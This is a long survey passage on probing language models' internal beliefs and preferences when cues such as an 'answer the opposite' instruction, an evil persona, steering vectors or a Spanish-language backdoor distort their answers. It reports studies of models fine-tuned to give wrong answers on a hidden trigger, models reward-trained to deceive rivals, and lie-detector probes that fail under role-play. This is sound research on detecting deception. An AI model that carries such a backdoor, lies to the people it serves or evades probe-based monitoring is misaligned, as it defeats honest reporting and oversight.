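Feng and colleagues compared the probe with direct questions to the model, such as "What is the occupation of John?", using two scores. *Exact match* is the share of passages for which the whole list of facts is right. The *Jaccard index* gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts in both the recovered and true lists by the number in either. If each list has six facts and they share four, the index is 4/8, or 0.5.

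The first cue was the sentence "Always answer the opposite", placed before the passage. The researchers tried it on the templated passages, on short stories that a second model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The second cue was Spanish itself, used as a *backdoor*, or hidden trigger. They fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, as an attacker might if the users spoke only English.

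| Passage and cue | Model: exact match | Model: Jaccard | Probe: exact match | Probe: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Template, "opposite" | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Story, "opposite" | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Spanish story, "opposite" | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
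| Spanish story, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The instruction to answer the opposite had almost no effect on the probe in any of the three settings, and it only partly reversed the model's answers. The Jaccard index of 0.49 is about what a list with four of the six facts right would score, so the instruction introduced errors into nearly every list but left many individual answers correct.

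The backdoor is a more severe test, because the fine-tuned model got every fact wrong. The probe's Jaccard index was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the original model on Spanish stories, so most of the information survived, but exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The fine-tuning may have damaged the represented facts or shifted the activations so that a probe built for the original model fitted them less well. Fine-tuning another copy on *correct* answers to the same Spanish questions would help to separate these explanations. If the probe's score fell just as far on that copy, training on wrong answers would not explain the drop.

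The third cue was gender stereotypes. Feng and colleagues wrote passages that stated the genders of two people in different occupations, sometimes matching a stereotype and sometimes contradicting it. They then asked the model for the gender of the person in a given occupation, and used a probe to check whether the binding subspace linked that occupation more strongly to "male" or "female". The model's answers and the probe were both less accurate when the passage contradicted the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased.

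Here the stereotype appears to partly change the represented state, by affecting how the model links people to genders as it reads, and then to affect the answer again. The first effect is a belief change. If so, an experimenter who saw only that the probe was more accurate than the model's answers could wrongly conclude that the whole bias arises when the model produces its answer.

The probe also makes mistakes about which attribute belongs to which person. When a passage introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, exact match fell to 44 per cent. In most failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Feng and colleagues think the binding subspace partly records word order, and they found signs that the model relies on word order too. The probe still outperformed the model on anti-stereotypical passages with the reversed order.

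### Reward-trained models and a probe that follows the output

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) bears on the ambiguity in the transfer design. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for a false answer. It earned 1.5 points for giving a rival a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, it gave every rival in the test a false answer.

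A probe trained on ally and rival prompts together could still read the true bit from the final-layer activations on rival prompts, with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 against the true bit on the same activations, averaged over three training runs. By itself, the second result would suggest that the model represents the bit as reversed whenever a rival asks.

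The low score follows from how the labels relate. With an ally, the true bit *t* and the prescribed answer *a* are always equal, so training a probe on one is the same as training it on the other. With a rival, *a* = 1 − *t*, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for the truth. A "truth probe" that scores 0.006 therefore scores 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer, it also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found.

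The mixed training used about twice as many examples and needed correct labels for rival prompts, so the improvement may not come only from separating truth from output. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe could also have been reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore ran a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model in that version was told to deceive instead of being trained with rewards, and it did not deceive rivals reliably.

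Retraining the probe for every cue can also make beliefs appear to change. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally examples had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified held-out ally examples perfectly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. The fixed probe is more reliable here, but fixed probes can fail too. One that Jayabahu trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred ones.

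### Personas in larger models

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Their cues were 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They collected the model's true answers as a helpful assistant and its false answers in character, and checked whether eight existing probes could tell them apart.

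On Llama, most existing probes did reasonably well, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the persona prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

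Much of the trouble seems to come from compliance, because the true answer in ordinary training data is usually also the one that follows the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes ranked the false answers above the true ones. The exception was a probe that gave reversed readings on the original persona data (AUROC 0.196).

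They then trained a new probe on examples that included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.980 on the original persona data and 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt, and it never fell below 0.900 in either condition on any of the three models. So in models much larger than the quirky ones, activations still separate true from false statements under a persona prompt. However, this probe reads the activations after a complete answer, so it shows only that the model distinguishes true from false sentences once they are written. It does not show that the model represented the fact while choosing what to write.

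*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar reasons to train probes on varied contexts. Probes trained on any one of its five types of truth transferred to the others but did poorly on sycophantic lying and on lying that inverts expectations. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A model's truth readout also flips in some conversations, so we cannot assume that a readout that is stable under one cue will be stable under another.

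### Output rule or drive

An unchanged world state is evidence against belief change, but it fits an output rule as well as it fits a drive. "Always answer the opposite" is an output rule, and the quirky models could have learned a similar one, to apply the faulty rule when the prompt names Bob. Four of the datasets ask questions of the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?", so a model that repeats Bob's error can be right about what Bob thinks. Like the blue light, the name may have changed the model's belief about which answer training rewards.

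In Jayabahu's experiments, a Llama and a Mistral model trained on the same game learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was. The mixed probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000, just as it did for the Gemma model, which always gave the false answer and so had to use the bit. The world-state readout therefore does not distinguish these two policies.

The game's prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so the Gemma model could not have learned simply to produce a particular letter for rivals. It had to combine the bit, the speaker and the letter code. It could still have learned a rule for constructing replies from these, or it could have learned a tendency to leave rivals misinformed.

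Decoding the truth from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Mallen and colleagues changed activations along their probe directions and found fairly small effects in the middle layers, where one of their probe types transferred best. Feng and colleagues' swap test is stronger evidence of use, but they ran it on ordinary passages, without the cues that distorted the answers.

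A model can also hold a fact but answer wrongly without any cue. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models lists that paired names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for one person's task. When gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe still found the right task 73 per cent of the time. These are plain errors, so a mismatch between the probe's result and the model's answer need not come from a drive or a learned rule.

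A model's output scores can carry the truth even when its answer is wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the truth Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so it reveals Z, but it is always below 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. On the inputs that a fully trained Pythia-1.4B got wrong, they detected no advantage for a probe of the final activations over a probe of the scores.

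The two main demonstrations also use models that are now old and small. The largest quirky model has 12 billion parameters and Tulu-2 has 13 billion. The newer experiments include models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they use different probes and different kinds of falsehood. They therefore extend the conclusion to larger models without repeating the Alice and Bob test or the propositional probes on them.

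An experimenter could distinguish a drive from an output rule by changing what a false answer achieves. For example, the experimenter could add to the prompt that the rival will believe the opposite of whatever the model replies. A model with a drive to leave rivals misinformed should now give them the true answer, while one that has only learned to give rivals the false answer should keep giving it. The readout of the secret bit should not change in either case, and a second probe would have to confirm that the model represents the fact that the rival will believe the opposite of its reply.

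## Probing preferences while a persona changes them

If a drive rather than an output rule caused an agent to reverse its choice, the agent's valuation of its options should have changed too. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in two language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

A *descriptive* representation encodes a property of a thing, such as an ice cream being cold. An *evaluative* representation encodes how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context, such as the ice cream being good. The two are easy to confuse because, if a model likes mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its preferences well. One way to separate them is to change what the model likes while keeping the task the same.

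### From choices to a preference readout

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, which included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one and complete it. From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, gives the formula:

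P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model is equally likely to choose either of two tasks with equal utility. If two tasks' utilities differ by 1, the model has an 84 per cent chance of choosing the one with higher utility.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe, *u*·*h* + *b*, to predict these utilities from the residual-stream activations *h* at the end of a prompt containing a single task. They call *u* the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the probe's output correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

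To find out how much of this the wording of the tasks could explain, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted preferences better, but the size of the gap depends on the encoder. The earlier report used a very small one, which reached 0.35 on new topics against 0.82 for the Gemma probe, and a reader objected that this was unfair. A larger encoder then came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on Gemma before its instruction training. Much of the model's preference can therefore be predicted from the content of the task.

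### The evil persona

For the reversal, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics. They inserted a response that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the response. They did this first with no persona prompt, leaving the model as its default character, the Assistant, and then with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

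| Harmful score minus benign score | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference probe scored harmful responses lower under the Assistant and higher under the evil persona. When the text encoder was given the same conversations, the difference in its scores shrank by about two thirds but did not reverse. The words alone can therefore account for some of the change. The encoder's scores for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so it was capable of showing a reversal.

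A persona prompt might also disturb the readout regardless of which persona it describes. As a control, Gilg and colleagues used Aura, a persona that claims to have subjective experience and prefers philosophical reflection to routine work, but still ranks harmful requests among its least-liked tasks. Under Aura, the difference between harmful and benign scores shrank but did not reverse. This suggests that part of the shrinkage under Damien Kross comes from having a persona at all.

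The reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only after the inserted response. The difference shrank without changing sign on Qwen after the response, and on both models at the end of the user's request. Gilg and colleagues trained the Gemma probe at the end of the request, where the model is about to act. A readout that fully followed the evil persona's preferences should have reversed there too.

### Smaller changes of preference

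Other prompts, such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite, changed one preference at a time. For each task, Gilg and colleagues compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the probe's output. The two changes had a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the subject in the prompt.

A probe could do this by detecting that the prompt praises or criticises something the task mentions. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested conflicting preferences, for example by pairing a mathematics problem about cheese with a prompt that expressed love of cheese and boredom with mathematics. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to express dislike of a subject instead of interest in it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

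These prompts are closer to information-free cues than the Damien Kross prompt is. Telling the model to adore cheese gives it little reason to change its beliefs about what a cheese task involves, although the instruction does indicate which choice the user expects.

### One probe for several personas

Gilg and colleagues also measured the full set of preferences under six personas and tested whether the probe trained on the Assistant could predict them. The evil persona is the most informative case because its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. A probe that still reproduced the Assistant's preferences exactly under the evil persona would therefore correlate at −0.146 with that persona's utilities. The trained probe, reading activations under the evil persona, correlated at +0.243.

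The correlation of 0.243 is positive, so the readout moved towards the new persona's preferences, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in them. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on each of seven personas and tested them on the other six. All 42 combinations beat their corresponding baselines, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The predictions still leaned towards the training persona. For pairs of personas, they had a correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities even after the researchers removed what the tested persona's utilities explained. A probe trained on the Assistant may therefore understate how far another persona's preferences have moved.

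The result for the evil persona also depends on how it is measured. In the earlier report, the probe scored −0.16 on a Damien Kross persona, using a different set of tasks, a neighbouring layer and a different position in the prompt. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, transfer between that character and the Assistant almost disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Transfer succeeded for characters trained into a smaller Llama model, so the failure may be specific to the larger model or to the sadistic character.

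### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector can affect choice, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's words at layer 23 of Gemma and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. The added vector was at most 6 per cent of the typical activation size at that layer. Reversing the sign of the intervention moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector also controlled choices under all six personas, moving the chance from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

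In the earlier report, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model had no firm preference. The change of layer probably explains much of the improvement, since the later work found that steering is most effective between layers 17 and 26. However, the evil persona's reversal was measured at layer 32. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, so the vector whose readout reversed is not the one that controlled the choices. They found that the directions from layer 26 onwards are very similar to each other, but layer 23 is outside that range.

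Steering a choice with a vector also doesn't show that the model normally relies on that vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, so the model must be able to choose by other means. Removing random directions changed more choices. In a pilot with ten pairs on Qwen, steering had almost no effect at any layer tested, even though the Qwen probe predicts preferences better than the Gemma probe.

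### Preference or compliance

Gilg and colleagues argue in an appendix that the preference vector does not track how well a task complies with the persona prompt. When they added the vector to the words of the benign task, the evil persona chose that task. If the vector had made the model comply more with its persona, the evil persona should have moved towards the harmful task whichever task they steered. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation weakened the steering only slightly, from a range of 0.06–0.94 to 0.10–0.90.

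Their other arguments concern the readout. They trained the probe without any persona prompt, and on Llama it transferred to characters that needed no such prompt. When a prompt expressed love of mathematics and dislike of cheese, the probe also followed the model's choices about mathematics problems involving cheese, which the prompt didn't settle.

The steering result is good evidence that the vector doesn't make the model more obedient to its persona. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the vector marks a task as the one to do in the present context, since marking a benign task this way would also make the evil persona choose it. Gilg and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how prominent a task is. A reader of the earlier report raised a similar possibility, that the probe detects what is likely to appear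 in the answer. The report's author replied that the probe is applied to each task alone, outside any choice. But a model processing a single harmful request may already represent whether it will refuse.

Steering in open-ended conversation gives mixed evidence on whether the vector represents compliance. Under the evil persona, Gemma sometimes refused to play the role until Gilg and colleagues added the vector, which is the effect a compliance vector would have. Under the Assistant persona, adding the vector did not make Gemma's answers more evil. At high strength, the vector made the model turn down work as beneath it, which is hard to explain as compliance.

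### A preference readout that also follows truth

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues took factual claims that both Gemma and Qwen judged correctly, and either asked the model to state them or inserted them as its answer to a question. The average scores for true and false claims differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the difference measured at the end of the request reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations.

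These numbers could mean that the model prefers saying true things, but prefers saying false ones when playing a liar. They could also mean that the truth direction flips under role-play. If the score for a claim falls when a cue appears, the probe alone can't show whether the model now doubts the claim or would rather not say it.

Steering with the preference vector can also change the model's factual reports about a text. Gilg and colleagues wrote nine long business requests that concealed an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote a harmless version of each, with a routine detail in place of the problem. Without steering, Gemma never raised a concern about the harmless versions. When they subtracted the vector from the routine detail, Gemma reported a nonexistent problem 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per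 cent when they steered a neutral passage of similar length. The model may have disliked the detail and invented a reason, or the vector may have changed what it took the detail to mean.

### What the evil persona might believe

Gilg and colleagues did not run a world-state probe alongside the preference probe. A task's utility, like a door's value, depends partly on what the model expects to happen if it completes the task. Under the Damien Kross prompt, Gemma might represent a request for a threatening message as part of a story with no real victim. That belief would raise the task's utility without any drive towards cruelty.

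The text encoder does not rule this out, because it represents the words of the conversation and not what Gemma takes to be true. The truth probes of von Klinski and colleagues kept working under personas with false beliefs, but they do not rule it out either, because they cover factual statements and not the consequences of carrying out a task.

World-state probes would read whether a request is sincere, whether anyone would be hurt and whether the response would work. An experimenter could train them under the Assistant and apply them unchanged under the evil persona. If their readouts stayed the same while the preference readout reversed, the case for drive activation would be much stronger than it is now. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* instead infers values from behaviour alone, using a model's moves in a grid world.

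### Steering patience and fear

Experimenters can also try to induce a drive directly. Telling a model that a situation is urgent gives it information as well as pressure. For example, one message in *Under Pressure* (2026) tells a coding model that the system is down and that every minute of delay costs real users. Steering needs no such message. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are candidates for steering. But steering can still change what the model represents about the world, so the experimenter has to check its factual answers.

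Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered how patient Qwen3-32B was when choosing between money now and more money later. They subtracted the average activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it chose. They then measured how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent. At one layer, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, this ratio rose from 2.67 without steering to 8.34 with the strongest steering towards the short term, and fell to 1.12 with the strongest steering towards the long term. Random directions had smaller and inconsistent effects.

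Every prompt stated both amounts and the delay, but Mráz and Shenk did not ask the model to repeat them under steering, or to say how likely it thought the later payment was. A model that valued money equally at any time, but gave the later payment only a 12 per cent chance of arriving, would also demand about 8.34 times as much. The strongest steering was also a large disturbance, adding a vector more than a third the size of the activations. The strongest push towards the long term made the model's plans worse on a travel-planning test.

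*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to check the facts. The researchers offered the smaller Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first could meet. Without steering, the model chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late, and its choice depended mainly on which option came first. If steering makes such a model choose the later sum more often, the model may have become more patient or may be ignoring the deadline. As with Gemma's preference vector, the best layers for steering (19 to 22) came before the best layer for reading (26).

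*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested how fear affects the facts a model reports. Zhou took a fear direction from a vision-language model's activations on emotional photographs, after filtering out images of damaged buildings. The model then assessed photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of them unsafe. Without steering, it called 27.0 per cent of the unsafe buildings unsafe. Adding the fear direction raised this to 75.7 per cent, and subtracting the direction reduced it to zero. A happiness direction and a random one had no significant effect.

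Zhou analysed the change with signal detection theory, which describes a judge by two numbers. With H as the share of unsafe buildings called unsafe and F as the share of other buildings called unsafe,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)  and  c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of building apart, and *c* measures how much evidence the judge requires before calling one unsafe. Fear lowered *c* from 1.354 to −0.161, while d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028, so the judge got no better at telling the buildings apart. The fall in *c* could reflect either a drive towards caution or a uniform change in belief. If fear made every building look worse by the same amount δ, both Φ⁻¹ terms would rise by δ, so *c* would fall by δ and d′ would stay the same, just as they would if the judge had only become more cautious.

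The task's two steps allow a more direct test. The model first describes each building, then uses the description to decide whether the building is safe. When Zhou steered only the second step, with the descriptions fixed, the fear direction had 5.6 per cent of its full effect. Steering only the first step produced 94.4 per cent of the full effect, so the fear direction changed the decision almost entirely by changing how the model described the buildings.

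The change was more than an exaggeration of the damage. Adding and subtracting the fear direction both made the reported damage more severe on average, although they had opposite effects on the decisions. Even agreement on the type of construction fell to 27 of the 65 buildings. The fear direction therefore did not act as a drive that left the agent's beliefs unchanged.

*CARD* (2026) reports the converse case. It steered four vision-language models along a belief direction and asked them about the protagonists in various scenarios. Accuracy on what the protagonists believed and knew rose by 2.7 to 10.6 percentage points, while accuracy on what they intended to do hardly changed. The questions were about other agents rather than the models' own choices, but *CARD* measured beliefs and actions under the same steering, unlike the experiments on patience.

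## Estimating beliefs and values together in a grid world

Gilg and colleagues measured two language models' preferences but not their beliefs. Two related studies of a third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, come closer to measuring both. In each, the model moves one step at a time through a small maze drawn in text, and the experimenters know the maze's true state and the best move at every step.

### Mistakes that are correct on a decoded map

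Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked whether the model's wrong moves follow from wrong beliefs about the maze. They used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started to reason. A probe used these activations to predict what each cell contained, such as a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. The researchers call the combined predictions a *cognitive map*. A small neural network probe got about 70 per cent of cells right, and a linear probe 39 per cent.

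They then worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Taken at face value, this means more than half of the errors came from false beliefs rather than a weak drive to reach the goal.

Other figures in the study weaken that conclusion. The model's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time, but on the true grid about 87 per cent of the time. If the map captured what the model believed, the moves should fit the map better than they fit the true grid. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the true grid (86.6 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest). In those cases, the probe probably decoded the model's belief incorrectly. A move that is wrong on the true grid can also be optimal on an inaccurate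 map by chance, because two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally across open floor.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions only roughly, so picking one cell for the agent and one for the goal loses information. When they allowed three to ten candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates also make any move more likely to count as optimal.

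The comparison assumes the agent wants to reach the goal square and tests whether a move suits that goal, so it can't detect a change in what the agent wants.

### Estimating values as well

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* estimates the model's values from its choices instead of assuming them. It uses one fixed 9 by 9 grid with 39 cells that the agent can enter. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key first. A state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. At each step the model sees the whole grid and whether it is carrying the key, but nothing about earlier steps. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They measured each decision twice, once by forcing a move straight from the prompt and once after the model had reasoned.

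For beliefs, they trained separate probes for the position, the key and the door. They then multiplied the three sets of probabilities and rescaled the results over the 142 valid states to get a belief q(s), the probability that the probes assign to each state *s*.

For values, they used *one-step inverse reinforcement learning*. Each state gets a value g(s), a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state. If move *a* in state *s* leads to state T(s, a), the value model applies the softmax rule to the four possible moves, which gives that move the probability

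P(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σₐ′ exp(g(T(s, a′)))

The researchers chose the weights that made the recorded moves as likely as possible. The method is "one-step" because it compares moves only by the states they lead to immediately.

### Splitting the regret

Write Q(s, a) for g(T(s, a)), the value of a move in a given state, and E for an average over states weighted by the belief q. The *expected regret* of the move the agent made is the average difference between the best move in each state and the move it made:

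Δ = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

The agent has to choose one move without knowing which state it is in. The most it can expect from a single move is maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)]. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back splits the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I, where

R = maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)]

R is the *belief-action gap*, the value the agent loses by not making the best move given its own belief. I is the *value of perfect information*, the amount the agent could expect to gain by learning the state before moving. Neither can be negative, because the best single move is at least as good as the one the agent made, and choosing a move for each state is at least as good as choosing one move for all states.

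Suppose the agent gives probability 0.7 to one state and 0.3 to another. Action 1 is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and action 2 is worth 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Action 1 then has an expected value of 0.7, and action 2 has 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. An agent that knew the state would take action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If the agent takes action 2, its expected regret is 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42. R makes up 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15 of this, and I makes up 0.97 − 0.7 = 0.27. If it takes action 1, R is zero and the expected regret is 0.27.

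Neither part measures whether the belief is true. An agent that is certain it is in the first state and takes action 1 has an R and an I of zero, even if it is in the second state and gets nothing.

### The effect of reasoning

The researchers compared these quantities before and after reasoning, both for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

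| Quantity | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning reduced R, but the decoded belief became more spread out. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the rise in entropy over all decisions is equivalent to going from about four and a half equally likely states to eight. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* concludes that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

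A less accurate probe could produce the same pattern. In the worked example, suppose the agent is certain of the first state throughout but takes action 2. A probe that reads this belief correctly gives (1, 0), so R is 0.6 and I is 0. If the probe then becomes inaccurate and gives (0.5, 0.5), actions 1 and 2 have expected values of 0.5 and 0.65. Action 2 now looks like the right choice, so R falls to 0 and I rises to 0.30, even though the agent has not changed.

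There are reasons to suspect that this happened. The prompt shows the agent's position, so it would be odd for the model to be unsure between eight states. When the researchers compared the methods on 15 decisions, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while probe accuracy ranged from 73.3 to 100 per cent depending on the direction. In new states, the position probe found the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it, compared with 2.6 per cent for guessing. Reasoning may have changed how the model encodes its position without making the model less certain.

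R also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe's top answer was right both before and after reasoning. But because so few position readings were correct in new states, nearly all of these decisions must come from states the probes had trained on. Entropy also rose in this group, from 1.106 to 1.811, so the probes' probabilities became more spread out even though their top answers stayed right.

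The size of R is also hard to interpret, because choices are partly random under the value model. If two moves differ in value by 1, an agent that follows the model exactly will take the worse one 27 per cent of the time, so R averages 0.27. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians attribute such randomness to momentary preferences that the agent knows about but the observer does not. On that interpretation, the agent made no mistake even though R is positive.

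### Correct reports and wrong moves

To follow decisions as they formed, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In a smaller sample of 46 decisions, they also asked the model, at each point, six questions about neighbouring walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those changes (2.1 per cent) did any answer switch between correct and incorrect. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all six answers stayed correct.

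These changes of mind therefore rarely came from correcting or making an error about one of those six facts. They could still have come from other beliefs, since a model can be right about where the neighbouring walls are and revise its estimate of which route is shorter. Counting only whether an answer is correct also misses changes in confidence. Adding the answers to measures of the model's progress and confidence did improve predictions of whether a good preferred move would soon give way to a bad one.

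In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. Taken at face value, these reports mean that a false belief about the wall can't explain the moves. But the researchers chose the set containing these cases for its failures, and they asked about the wall in a separate run. The question may have led the model to work out something about the wall that it had not used when it chose the move.

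Other researchers have found the same pattern, known as the *knowing-doing gap*, in different tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures it in tasks where a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It compares the option that comes out best in the model's written calculation with the one it then picks.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four language models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as port congestion, came and went. They compared each model with a reference policy that received the same observations, so a model's shortfall can't come from having seen less. This removes a loss similar to I. The models identified 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems in their written explanations, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, where 1 matches the reference policy and 0 matches a simple restocking rule that ignores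 warning signs. Some of the shortfall may still come from beliefs, because the reference policy was given the true odds of each problem and the models had only a verbal description.

### Changing the reasoning text

The researchers next tested what controls the choice of move. In one experiment, they joined the prompt from one decision to part of the reasoning from a second decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the second decision's move a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the first decision's move 0.13 to 0.17.

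A second experiment added one sentence to the model's own reasoning, claiming that another look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar but neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases, so the extra text alone explains little of the effect.

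These experiments show that the reasoning text influences the choice, but not how. Borrowed reasoning can describe a different position in the maze, so it may change the model's representation of its own position. The added sentence is presented as evidence about the grid, but it also names a move that the model could copy. Either a belief change or an output rule would produce the switch.

### Changing the activations

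Editing activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced choice had much less effect. A probe could predict how decided the model was from these activations, with a rank correlation of 0.771. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer, and changed the move in some way in 25.0 per cent.

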